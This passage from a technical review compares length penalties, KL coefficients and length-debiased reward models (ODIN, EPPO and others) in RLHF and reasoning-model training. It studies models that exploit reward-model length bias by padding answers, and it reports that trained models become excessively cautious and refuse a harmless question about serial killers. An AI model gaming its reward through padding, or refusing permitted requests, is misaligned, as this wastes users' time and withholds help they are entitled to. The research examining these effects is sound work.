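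By this mechanism, a length penalty large enough to push most rewards below zero could encourage longer answers. Rewards on WebGPT averaged −0.45 before any penalty. The analysis concerns how PPO averages its loss over the tokens of an answer, and a value model that predicts rewards well should weaken the effect, so it is unclear how much the effect matters with a learned reward.

### Sweeps with newer algorithms

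Most recent sweeps use GRPO or a close relative, on tasks where a program or a model can check the answer. In that setting a correct answer earns a known reward, usually 1, so developers can choose α to ensure that no saving in length makes up for a wrong answer.

In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a small penalty of α · len(y) / 4,096, where 4,096 tokens was the maximum answer length. With α = 0.1, an answer could lose at most 0.1 points for length, while correctness was worth 0.9. They first trained each model without a penalty, then continued with α at 0 or 0.1. On MATH500, the penalty cut a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's average answer from 1,929 to 1,105 tokens and raised accuracy from 77.2% to 80.4%. Two other models also gave shorter answers with slightly higher accuracy. Because they tested only two values of α,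 the results don't show how large the penalty could be before it stopped helping.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length* reports experiments that trained three models on mathematics with several kinds of length penalty at many strengths. In many cases accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. One penalty subtracted a small amount per token, multiplied by the share of correct answers to that prompt. At 0.0001 per token, a correct 5,000-token answer loses 0.5 on a prompt that the model always solves and about 0.03 on one that it solves once in 16 tries. With the best setting of this penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 at about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

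The study concludes that the best strength varies by method and model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the run without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised run. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four tests, two of the models scored higher the longer their answers were, across the whole range of the sweep, which suggests that the best strength also varies with the difficulty of the problems. Strong penalties also did worse when every run got the same computing time, so the reason was not simply that short answers provide fewer tokens to learn from.

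The coefficient can also be wrong because it penalizes good answers for being long. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a GRPO-based method in which a second model marked answers as correct. Each correct answer lost reward in proportion to how many standard deviations longer it was than the average correct answer, with α = 0.2. The weight also grew with the number of correct answers in the group. In a group of eight with seven correct, the formula subtracts 0.15 per standard deviation. The group's average reward is 0.875, so a correct answer more than about 0.8 standard deviations longer than the average correct one falls below that average, and GRPO would train the model to avoid it.

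Tan and colleagues found that this hurt training accuracy, so they clipped the advantages to make them always positive for correct answers and never positive for wrong ones. With clipping and their other changes, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.1% over four tests with 4,656 tokens per answer, against 71.3% and 7,263 tokens for plain GRPO. Clipping limits the damage when α is too high, but α still has to be chosen.

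Learned rewards make this sign problem much worse. In a controlled test, Weng and colleagues applied GR³'s multiplicative penalty, at the same strength, to a fixed set of answers. The penalty reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages when they used the reward model's graded scores, but only 0.30% when they converted those scores to 0 or 1. Graded scores within a group are often close together, so a tiny adjustment for length can decide which answers count as above average. A coefficient that is safe for mathematics may therefore be far too strong for chat, which fits the much smaller α that Li and colleagues chose there.

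A length limit can also be too strict for only some prompts. *DLER* (2025) studied truncation at a target length, using tasks whose answers can be checked and 16 answers per prompt. For many prompts, all 16 answers exceeded the limit and scored zero, so easy prompts with short answers dominated the updates. Average length levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. Leaving out prompts that were too easy or too hard let the model use more of the allowed length. A sign of this problem is an average length far below the limit together with a large share of prompts whose answers all score zero.

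### Coefficients that adjust during training

A developer usually has a better idea of the acceptable answer length than of the right α. LACONIC starts from the length and lets training find the coefficient. Its reward is

R′ = R − w · max((len(y) − B) / B, 0)

After each batch, the code updates the weight:

w ← w + η · (mean length / B − 1)

and keeps the result between 0 and a ceiling. The step size η controls how fast w moves. If answers average more than B tokens, w rises, and if they average less, it falls. At w = 0 the method is ordinary GRPO. This is a Lagrangian method, a standard way to maximise one quantity while holding another within a limit.

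The update can raise w much faster than it lowers it. With η = 0.1, answers averaging twice the budget raise w by 0.1 per step, while answers averaging 10% under it lower w by 0.01. If w climbs too high while answers are still shortening, it takes many steps to come down. The ceiling on w limits this overshoot. Liu and colleagues set it to B / (L_max − B), where L_max is the generation cap, so that even the longest correct answer never scores below a wrong answer within the budget. With B = 2,000 and a cap of about 4,000 tokens, the ceiling is about 1.

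Liu and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics. Averaged over four tests, their method shortened DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Training with Arora and Zanette's penalty at a fixed coefficient gave 47.2% accuracy at 3,277 tokens. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, Liu and colleagues' method scored 44.6% with 2,914 tokens and plain GRPO scored 44.5% with 4,892, both below the untrained model's 46.7%. The comparison used only one fixed coefficient, so a better-tuned one might have closed some of the gap.

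The budget applies to the average answer length during training, and test answers can exceed it. With B = 2,000, answers to AIME 2024 averaged 3,976 tokens. The method's theoretical guarantee is also loose, since it allows the constrained model's reward to fall below that of the best possible model within the budget by up to B / L_max, which here is about 0.5 out of 1.

*Leash* (2025) uses the same kind of update, raising the coefficient when the average length is above the target and lowering it when the average is below. With a target of 4,000 tokens and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one of its two variants shortened answers faster and then kept their length lower and steadier, with comparable accuracy.

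A controller can watch accuracy instead of length. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises the coefficient when training accuracy is above a reference value and lowers it when accuracy is below:

w ← max(0, w + η · (accuracy − reference accuracy))

The coefficient stops changing only when accuracy equals the reference. If the model becomes more accurate than the reference, the penalty keeps growing until the improvement is gone, so the reference effectively sets the final model's accuracy. A developer who picks a low reference will get short answers but lose accuracy that training could have gained.

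The simplest schedule turns the penalty on and off. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains models to judge code by testing it, uses this schedule. While the penalty is on, it penalizes an answer only if the answer earns at least 0.9 of raw reward and exceeds a length threshold relative to its group, and at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward. Compared with a run from the same checkpoint without length control, this shortened answers and avoided a late decline in average reward. A run with the penalty on continuously did worse. Median length fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, the number of tool-use steps fell from 10 to 7, and the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The drop in tool use suggests the model was saving tokens by investigating less.

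Weng and colleagues adjust the strength for each group of answers, and their method has the most evidence from a learned reward of those covered here. They scale the length bonus to the spread of scores in the group, then reduce it when the above-average answers differ clearly in quality, so brevity counts most when the good answers score about the same. In their sweeps, this adjustment could change the strength by a factor of two. A version with a fixed strength kept every advantage's sign but retained substantially less of the quality gain.

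The tests of the length and accuracy controllers all used tasks with checkable answers, and applying the controllers to PPO with a reward model raises two difficulties. A learned score has no equivalent of the 1 point for a correct answer, so w has no natural ceiling, and the value model has to relearn its predictions each time w changes. However, a controller that holds the average length at B would adjust to the drifting slope without anyone measuring it, because w would keep rising until tokens past the budget no longer raised the reward after the penalty. Without a ceiling, a reward model that strongly favours length could push w high enough for the penalty to swamp differences in quality, so the developer would have to decide beforehand how many points of reward a long answer may lose.

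## Do penalised models write better answers at the same length?

A well-chosen α keeps answers at the length a developer wants, but they may be no better than what plain PPO would have written at that length. A win rate cannot show whether they are better, because the penalty changes both length and quality. When Singhal and colleagues' penalised model lost to plain PPO on RLCD, its shorter answers may have left out something useful, or the judges may simply have preferred longer ones.

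### A score for every length

Language models used as judges often favour long answers, and some open models have climbed public leaderboards by writing more. Chen and colleagues therefore judge a training method by a curve rather than a single score. They train many models with the method under different settings and plot each model's score against its average answer length. The upper edge of the points, the Pareto front, is the best score the method reached at each length. One method beats another if its front is higher at the same length.

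Suppose plain PPO, under three settings, scores 55 at 220 tokens, 62 at 260 and 66 at 300. Interpolating between the first two gives a score of about 58.5 at 240 tokens. A penalised run that scores 59 at 240 tokens is therefore only about as good as plain PPO at the same length. A penalised run that scored 64 at 240 tokens would be a real improvement, even though its win rate, unadjusted for length, would still be lower than that of the 300-token run.

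The score on the vertical axis in their plots is the win score:

Win score = 50 + 100 × (n_win − n_lose) / n

Here n_win and n_lose count the prompts on which the trained model beat or lost to Vicuna-7B, and n counts all prompts, including ties. GPT-4 rated each pair of answers in both orders, and the trained model won a prompt only if it won in one order and at least tied in the other. A model with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties on 300 prompts scores 70. Its ordinary win rate, counting a tie as half a win, would be 60%, because differences in win score are twice as large as differences in ordinary win rate.

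With 300 prompts the score is also noisy. If a fifth of the comparisons end in ties, the standard error near 50 is about 5 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between two single models could easily be noise. A front makes this worse because it keeps the best of many noisy scores. If the errors were independent, the best of four equally good models would score about 5 points above their true level. The bias is smaller than that because every model answers the same prompts and is compared with the same Vicuna answers, but a method with more runs still has some advantage.

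Two models with the same average length can still write answers of different lengths to the same prompt. One might write 240 tokens for everything, while another writes 40 for a simple fact and 440 for a travel plan. Both sit at the same place on the length axis, but a judge would probably prefer the model that varies its length. That difference in quality is real, so it is worth reading some answers as well as the curve.

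### Penalised runs on the curve

Chen and colleagues drew these fronts for PPO and for ReMax, a simpler algorithm with no value model. ReMax compares the reward of each sampled answer with the reward of the greedy answer, which the model writes by always picking the most probable next token. If both rewards include the length penalty, a sampled answer loses α for each token it is longer than the greedy answer and gains α for each token it is shorter.

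For both algorithms, the front was higher with a constant per-token penalty than without one. This is the most direct evidence that a per-token penalty can improve answers at a fixed length.

Unequal numbers of runs weaken the comparison. Chen and colleagues tested the penalty under fewer settings, so they restricted the plot to settings that all the methods shared. Within those settings, the penalised runs usually supplied more points, because one setting could appear with several values of α. A front drawn from four penalised runs would tend to be higher than one drawn from a single plain run even if α had no effect, so some of the improvement in the plot may come from the extra runs.

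The highest front came from runs with no length penalty and a different reward model, which Chen and colleagues call ODIN. ODIN has two output layers on top of one network, and training fits the sum of their scores to people's preferences. Extra training terms push one score to follow answer length and the other to have no correlation with it. They also keep the weights of the two layers at right angles so that the layers rely on different features. PPO or ReMax uses only the score that does not follow length. The penalised runs also had more points than ODIN's, so the number of runs can't explain ODIN's lead over them.

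In a wider comparison, Chen and colleagues tried to get the best results they could from the ordinary reward model, using methods including reward clipping, length penalties and a larger hyperparameter search. ODIN's front was still higher wherever answers averaged 210 tokens or more. They give less weight to shorter answers, arguing that Vicuna-7B averages 220 tokens and a model well below that may be leaving things out.

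After ODIN removed the correlation with length, the reward model was still much more accurate on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. On held-out preference data, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on those pairs and rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance, on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. Overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. The remaining gap may exist because some features that people like, such as worked examples, tend to come with length, or because pairs with a better short answer are harder to judge.

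Chen and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged other skills, using four standard benchmarks at average lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens. They write that ODIN could outperform the ordinary reward model at every length. It was ahead in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but no gap reached one point, so the benchmarks mainly show that neither reward model did much harm.

### The human study

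Eight college students compared ODIN's answers with those of penalised models trained on the ordinary reward model. Chen and colleagues took the best checkpoints from each front at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, the average answer lengths of Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Tulu 2 DPO 7B (a chat model built on Llama 2). They used 60 prompts at each length. Each rater judged 90 pairs in random order, choosing the better answer or calling the two similar, and at least three raters judged each pair.

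The raters preferred ODIN at all three lengths, and its margin grew as the answers got longer. This may be because the longer penalised checkpoints were trained with a lighter penalty or had grown long despite it, so more of the reward model's bias remained. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The result has several limits:

- With 60 prompts, the standard error of a win score is roughly 11 points, so only a large difference in one group would be convincing by itself.
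- The guidelines asked raters to value directness and brevity along with clarity and attention to what the user wanted. Matching the average length does not remove the effect of that instruction if one model pads its answers to simple questions.
- Chen and colleagues designed ODIN, chose the checkpoints and ran the study.
- The study has no plain PPO model without a penalty. It shows that people preferred ODIN to a penalty, and says nothing about whether they preferred a penalty to none.

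One example from the paper shows padding that a penalty can leave in place. Asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN model replied in 18 tokens that the claim was wrong and the sum was 8. The penalised PPO model made the same correction in 69 tokens, repeating it and adding that it was glad to help. At 0.001 per token, the largest α in the search, the 51 extra tokens reduce the reward by about 0.05, which a reward model that scores friendly endings highly could easily offset.

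### The penalty as another team's baseline

Miao and colleagues were testing their own method, EPPO, and had no stake in ODIN or the length penalty. EPPO subtracts reward when a quantity in the network's final layer, which they call "energy loss", drifts from its value in the SFT model. They link a large rise in energy loss to answers that exploit the reward model.

The length-penalised PPO run used Singhal and colleagues' formula with a smaller N for summaries of Reddit posts than for dialogue, so the same σ penalises each token 2.5 times as heavily in a summary. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. The table gives EPPO's wins and losses in percent for Llama 3 8B, with ties making up the rest. A narrower gap between wins and losses means a stronger opponent.

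| EPPO's opponent | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 72–9 | 69–11 | 62–14 | 81–9 |
| Plain PPO | 76–7 | 78–10 | 68–12 | 66–13 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59–11 | 46–21 | 51–20 | 57–18 |
| PPO with a length penalty | 69–9 | 52–18 | 58–16 | 46–22 |
| PPO with ODIN's reward model | 61–11 | 44–22 | 56–16 | 35–26 |

EPPO beat the penalised run on all four test sets, but by less than it beat plain PPO. The same holds for Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, so EPPO won all 16 comparisons with the penalised run. Averaged over the four models, EPPO's lead (wins minus losses) on harmless dialogue was 61 points over plain PPO but 26 over the penalised run, and on summaries it was 52 and 28. On helpful dialogue and AlpacaFarm, its lead over the penalised run was only 9 points smaller on each.

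The pattern makes sense because a good summary is short by definition and a harmful request often needs only a brief refusal. The penalty helped less on open questions, where extra length is more often useful.

ODIN's gap to EPPO is 10 to 15 points smaller than the penalised run's on three test sets and 2 points smaller on the fourth, AlpacaFarm. This supports Chen and colleagues' ranking of ODIN above the length penalty. The comparison comes from a team that invented neither method, and it uses a newer model and a different reward-model dataset.

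These comparisons are indirect because Miao and colleagues did not test the penalised run directly against plain PPO, and a judge's preferences among three models need not be transitive. They also did not match the lengths of the answers. If the penalty shortened answers as intended, a judge's bias towards long answers would have lowered the penalised run's score, so that bias probably doesn't explain its gain over plain PPO. But we can't tell from the figures where either run would fall on a curve of score against length.

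Miao and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They searched eight values for EPPO's coefficient and five for the KL penalty, but for the length penalty they set a single N per task, based on earlier recommendations and their own experience. Searching over N might have made the length-penalised run a stronger baseline.

For Llama 3 8B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two expert annotators gave similar results to GPT-4. The annotators did not know which model had written each answer. Against the penalised run on AlpacaFarm, EPPO won 58–16 according to GPT-4, 56–21 according to Claude and 54–17 according to the annotators. On summaries, the figures were 46–22, 49–26 and 45–25, in the same order.

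Miao and colleagues also tracked the win rate against the SFT model during training. Plain PPO improved at first and then got much worse. The penalised run was steadier but still declined towards the end. They attribute this decline to faults unrelated to length, such as excessive caution. Asked why serial killers evaded capture for so long in the 1970s and 1980s, plain PPO refused at length and urged the user to seek professional help. The penalised model also refused a harmless question, but in fewer words.

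### Later reward models trained to ignore length

Newer studies of length-debiased reward models rarely include both a length penalty and PPO. Zhao and colleagues include the penalty but avoided PPO because it takes a lot of computing and is sensitive to its settings. They instead used the reward model in two ways that need less computing. In best-of-8 sampling, the SFT model writes eight answers and the reward model picks one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reward model chooses a winner in each of 8,000 pairs of answers, and training shifts the language model towards the winners.

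Their score is the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model. It adjusts a single model's score for length, so it needs no sweep of runs, but it is reliable only if the adjustment is right. The table shows their results beside the PPO evidence. The figures in brackets are for the ordinary reward model with no penalty.

| Source | Model | Task | Penalty | Average length (tokens) | Result with the penalty |
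|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Vicuna-7B | Open-ended prompts, PPO and ReMax | Constant α per token | Matched along the curve | Front above no penalty, below ODIN |
| *ODIN*, human raters | Vicuna-7B | Open-ended prompts | Constant α per token | About 220, 238 and 265 | Raters preferred ODIN in all three groups |
| Miao and colleagues | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Dialogue, PPO | N = 250 | Not matched | Narrower loss to EPPO than plain PPO in 12 of 12 |
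| Miao and colleagues | The same four | Summaries, PPO | N = 100 | Not matched | Narrower loss to EPPO than plain PPO in 4 of 4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Dialogue, best of 8 | Fixed α per token | 144 (148) | 69.2 (68.3) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Dialogue, best of 8 | Fixed α per token | 158 (179) | 62.7 (62.9) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Dialogue, DPO | Fixed α per token | 227 (254) | 57.7 (58.6) |
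| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Dialogue, DPO | Fixed α per token | 250 (267) | 57.8 (57.4) |

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the penalty barely changed quality, with two scores slightly up and two slightly down, and it shortened answers by only 3 to 12%. Their fixed coefficient was probably too small. Subtracting the penalty raised the Qwen reward model's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer only from 56.9% to 59.0%, so it still ranked most pairs as before. Best-of-8 sampling also leaves less room than PPO to exploit a reward model's bias, because it can only choose among answers that the SFT model already writes.

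In all four settings, Zhao and colleagues' own reward model shortened answers by 16 to 31%, raised the length-controlled win rate by 2 to 4 points over the ordinary reward model, and beat ODIN. They tested only one penalty coefficient, so the results don't show how a well-tuned penalty would have done.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, ran PPO with Vicuna-7B on WebGPT data. They compared ODIN with balancing the preference data and with their own method, but did not test a length penalty. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also trained with PPO and used ODIN as a baseline, again without a length penalty. Their results show that ODIN is not always a large improvement. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, Llama 2 7B scored 3.12 with ODIN's reward model and 3.09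 with the ordinary one. With ODIN, it scored 1.5 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and nearly 3 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

### What a cost per token misses

Critics of the linear penalty make two complaints. The first is that a constant α cannot follow the curve that Zhao and colleagues measured, which rose steeply for short answers, then levelled off and sometimes turned slightly downward. An α large enough to offset the steep part penalises long answers too much, and an α suited to long answers is too small to stop the model padding short ones. The padded reply about 3 + 5 would be an example of the second case.

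Chen and colleagues make a similar point about ODIN. They trained it only to remove the linear correlation with length, but its rank correlations, which measure whether longer answers tend to score higher even when the relationship is not linear, also dropped to about zero. They think this helps to explain why ODIN beat the penalty. Zhao and colleagues respond that ODIN still assumes a linear relationship between reward and length. Their method first trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, whatever the shape of the curve, and then retrains the reward model so that its scores do not follow that prediction. It beat ODIN in all four settings, which is evidence that the shape matters, though the two reward models may differ in other ways.

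The other complaint is that a penalty per token discourages useful detail. Bu and colleagues contrast a request to explain something "like I'm five", where people tend to want a fuller answer, with a question about what gives garlic its spice, where they want a direct one. A fixed α penalises length equally in both cases. A reward model that ignores length everywhere also treats them alike, and Bu and colleagues' evidence concerns that kind of model, not a fixed α. Their ordinary reward model chose wrongly on 19% of the pairs they class as length-sensitive and on 64% of those they class as length-neutral. ODIN, which is designed to ignore length, chose wrongly on 45% and 39%, and its overall accuracy was lower, at 57.9% against 62.2%.

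Those figures are hard to interpret because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. If pairs count as length-sensitive because the longer answer was preferred, a reward model that always picks the longer answer gets them all right. Zhao and colleagues make this argument about their own data, where accuracy on such pairs also fell after debiasing. They treat the drop as a sign that the reward model has stopped using a shortcut, while Bu and colleagues treat it as lost information about what people want. Each interpretation could be right for different pairs, and accuracy on a fixed dataset can't show which one applies.

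The answers PPO produced are more informative. Bu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on the ordinary reward model, which averaged 261 tokens.

| Reward model | Average length (tokens) | All prompts | Length-sensitive prompts | Length-neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 125 | 25–45 | 20–56 | 30–34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28–31 | 26–40 | 30–22 |
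| Bu and colleagues' method | 228 | 37–28 | 40–30 | 34–26 |

The cells show wins and losses in percent. ODIN won on prompts that call for a direct answer and lost on prompts where people had preferred more detail. Bu and colleagues' reward model also has separate quality and length scores, but it keeps the length score and gives it a weight predicted from the prompt. This model won on both kinds of prompt. However, GPT-4o may favour longer answers, and the three methods rank in the same order as their average lengths. A curve of score against length would show whether the predicted weight improved the answers or only allowed longer ones.

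None of these studies tested a penalty whose α depends on the prompt in the same way. A developer who cannot retrain the reward model could use such a penalty instead, but would need another model to predict how detailed the answer to each prompt should be.

The case for the plain penalty is mostly practical. It leaves the reward model unchanged, while the alternatives need preference data and extra steps. Even Zhao and colleagues, who criticise its assumption, call it "simple and intuitive". Kim and colleagues' alternative, for example, uses a classifier to check that rewritten answers kept the original meaning, and treats a preference as length-biased when more than half of the rewrites reverse it. They then retrain the reward model on the corrected pairs.

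The length penalty compares better with more general fixes to the reward model than its simplicity suggests. Miao and colleagues tested three ways of combining five reward models and a fourth method that averages the weights of six. Judged by EPPO's lead over each method on Llama 3 8B, the length penalty did better than all four on harmless dialogue and better than two of them on summaries. It did worse than all four on helpful dialogue and AlpacaFarm, in one case by a single point.

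Searching for α adds to the compute that a length penalty needs. Chen and colleagues' PPO runs took about 11 hours each on eight A100 graphics processors, so trying four values of α takes about 44 hours on that machine, with every other setting held fixed. Their reward model also has settings, but they set both of its main weights to 1 without much tuning, and it adds nothing to search during PPO. They also report that it removed the need for reward clipping. For a team that already has the preference data, retraining the reward model may therefore take less compute than tuning the penalty. A team without the data has to run the search, but it can use the same runs to plot score against length. Scoring every checkpoint from the search, along with several unpenalised runs that ended at different lengths, shows whether any value of α did more than shorten the answers.

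## Can a larger KL coefficient do the same job?

A team that wants to avoid searching for α can try raising the KL coefficient β, which also affects length. Most PPO code already includes β, so this needs no new term in the reward. The KL term penalizes drift from the SFT model and does not measure length directly, but the penalty adds up over tokens, so a longer answer can receive a larger one.

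### How the KL term charges for length

PPO code does not compute the KL divergence exactly. It samples an answer and compares the answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under the SFT model. *ODIN* writes the term in this form, as β times the log of the ratio. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log of the ratio is a sum over tokens:

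log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_SFT(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. The average of this sum over sampled answers is the KL divergence. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) state in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, a study of an alternative to PPO, that when γ = 1, the KL divergence over whole answers equals the expected sum of the divergences at each position.

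The KL term is therefore a penalty per token, like α, but its size depends on how far the model has drifted from the SFT model at that token. It is zero where the two models agree, and it can be negative, giving a small bonus, when the model writes a token to which it now assigns a lower probability than the SFT model does.

If PPO has changed the model's wording throughout, so that it gives every token it writes 5% more probability than the SFT model would, each token adds ln 1.05, or about 0.049, to the sum. This lowers the reward by 0.002 per token at β = 0.04 and by 0.0059 at β = 0.12, so the larger β acts much like a length penalty with α near 0.005.

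Now suppose the wording is unchanged and the model has only become slower to stop. The SFT model ends its answer with probability 1/100 at each token, so its answers average 100 tokens. The trained model has lowered that probability to 1/230. Each token that continues the answer adds 0.0057 to the sum, and the end token subtracts 0.83, because the trained model gives it less than half the probability that the SFT model does. For a 230-token answer, the sum is 0.47.

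| Answer | Sum of log ratios | Cost at β = 0.04 | Cost at β = 0.12 | Cost at α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, wording drifted by 5% | 4.9 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 230 tokens, wording drifted by 5% | 11.2 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 230 tokens, model only slower to stop | 0.47 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 1.15 |

In the WebGPT illustration, the long answer scored 0.70 higher than the short one. A length penalty of 0.005 reduces that advantage by 0.65, regardless of why the model wrote more. If the model is only slower to stop, the KL term reduces it by 0.019 at the usual β, and matching the penalty would require a β of about 1.4. Padding is often text that the SFT model would readily have written, such as a second example or an offer of further help, so it can add little to the KL.

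### Tripling β on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues tested this by raising the KL coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.12. They went no higher because larger values impeded convergence, and they report that β and the batch size mattered most for stable training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, SFT model (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length, β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
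| Mean length, β = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Mean reward, SFT model | −0.45 | 0.05 | 4.40 |
| Mean reward, β = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 5.50 |
| Mean reward, β = 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 5.20 |
| Wins for β = 0.12 against β = 0.04 | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| Share of reward gain left within length buckets, β = 0.04 | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Share of reward gain left within length buckets, β = 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

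On WebGPT, the larger β worked roughly as a length penalty should. The model kept 56% of plain PPO's reward gain with 15% of its growth in length. On Stack, the model lost almost two thirds of the reward gain, and its answers still ran nearly to the 256-token cap. On RLCD, it lost about a quarter of the reward gain, and its answers got no shorter.

All three win rates are significantly below 50%. On WebGPT, the simulated judges may simply have preferred answers that were twice as long. Length can't explain the RLCD result, where the two models wrote answers of almost the same length and the one with the larger β still won only 43% of the time. This suggests that the larger β removed improvements unrelated to length.

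The bucket shares fit that reading. On RLCD, the share of the reward gain that remains when answers of equal length are compared fell from 27.2% to 19.1%. On WebGPT it rose to 15.1%, so longer answers still account for most of the gain. The reward gains used to calculate these shares still don't match the mean rewards in the table, so the two can't be combined.

The results may differ across the three datasets because the reward models reward length by different amounts. At β = 0.12, a 5% drift in wording adds a KL penalty of 0.0059 per token. That is just enough to cancel the 0.0054 of reward that each added token brought on WebGPT, but far too little to cancel the 0.013 on Stack or 0.031 on RLCD. The 5% is an assumption, and the true drift in these runs could be quite different. But any given β should restrain length least where the reward per added token is largest, and answers shortened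 much only on WebGPT, where it is smallest.

RLCD is also the only dataset where both the larger β and the linear length penalty produced a usable run. Both runs ended with a mean reward of 5.20, and the judges preferred the larger β to plain PPO 43% of the time and the penalty 44%. Answers averaged 97 tokens with the larger β and 72 with the penalty. For the same loss of reward, the penalty removed 22 of the 35 tokens that plain PPO had added, while the larger β removed none. This is weak evidence, because there was only one run of each, with one value of β and one of N.

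On WebGPT, the linear penalty did not converge. The omission rule, reward scaling and the larger KL coefficient produced responses of similar length, and won 48%, 49% and 45% of comparisons with plain PPO, respectively. With 500 prompts, differences of this size could be due to chance.

### Wider sweeps of β

Chen and colleagues tried β at 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 for PPO, though they did not finish every run at the lowest value. Without reward clipping, a larger β kept responses from growing too long, but the trained model stayed closer to Vicuna-7B, its starting point, and its win score fell. Smaller values gave the best results.

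They also used β to control length. Most of their ReMax models averaged more than 225 tokens, and ReMax has few other settings to vary, so they added runs with β from 0.005 to 0.0095 in steps of 0.0005 to get models with a wider range of output lengths. Adjusting β in small steps can therefore move a model along the curve of score against length. A length penalty is worth adding only if it can raise the score at a given length.

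Reward clipping mostly cancelled the effect of β at response lengths near Vicuna-7B's, probably because it removes the reward differences that the KL term counteracts. If a long answer scores 5 and a short one scores 3, both receive 2 after clipping at 2. The exact solution then gives them the same relative odds as the SFT model, whatever the value of β. Clipping also improved the runs with a large β more than Chen and colleagues expected.

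*ODIN* compares runs with and without a length penalty, using the same values of the KL coefficient β for both. The penalised runs reached a higher Pareto front, which suggests that the penalty helped in a way that varying β over those values did not. However, there were more penalised runs, which could also explain the higher front.

Miao and colleagues tested a much wider range of KL coefficients, from 0.0001 to 0.5, when they compared KL-penalised PPO with their own method, EPPO. The table again gives EPPO's win and loss percentages for Llama 3 8B, where a narrower gap means a stronger opponent. Miao and colleagues list PPO with a KL penalty as a separate method, so their plain PPO evidently had no KL term, unlike plain PPO in the study by Singhal and colleagues.

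| EPPO's opponent | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 68–12 | 66–13 |
| PPO, β = 0.0001 | 65–16 | 64–13 |
| PPO, β = 0.001 | 56–17 | 63–15 |
| PPO, β = 0.01 | 51–20 | 61–16 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 58–18 | 57–18 |
| PPO, β = 0.5 | 60–17 | 63–14 |
| SFT model | 62–14 | 81–9 |
| PPO with a length penalty | 58–16 | 46–22 |

Quality rose with β and then fell. The best value was 0.01 on AlpacaFarm's general instructions and 0.1 on summaries, for which Miao and colleagues trained a different reward model. On AlpacaFarm, the model trained with β = 0.5 was about as strong as the SFT model, as one would expect if the KL term had kept the two close. On summaries, the length penalty did better than every β they tried, even though they tried only one N for it.

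The same split appears in all four of their models. The KL-penalised run did better against EPPO than the length-penalised run in 11 of the 12 dialogue comparisons, and the length-penalised run did better in all four on summaries. EPPO's average leads over the KL-penalised and length-penalised runs were, respectively, 34 and 43 points on helpful dialogue, 21 and 26 on harmless dialogue, 24 and 34 on AlpacaFarm, and 35 and 28 on summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the human annotators ranked the two methods in the same order as GPT-4 on both of the test sets they judged.

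A length penalty suits summaries, which should be short. Dialogue can go wrong in many ways besides excess length, including needless refusals, and the KL term restrains all of them a little. This fits the training curves, in which the KL run avoided the length-penalised run's late decline but improved less. Miao and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to restricted exploration. Their win rates do not show whether the KL run's answers were shorter.

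A sweep of β can also be hard to interpret because training is noisy. Brown and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with PPO and with their own algorithm at many values of β, then plotted each model's reward against its distance from the SFT model. The curves went up and down instead of rising smoothly, which they attributed to random variation between runs.

### Distance and direction

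The KL term limits how far a model moves, whether or not the move is an improvement, and the reward alone determines the direction. At β = 0.04, a divergence of 10 subtracts 0.4 from the reward, whether it comes from correct arithmetic or friendlier endings.

In the exact solution, two answers to a prompt that have the same reward also have the same factor exp(R/β), so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the SFT model. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this known result as the baseline for studying imperfect checkers. They conclude that at the optimum, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong is the same for every β above zero.

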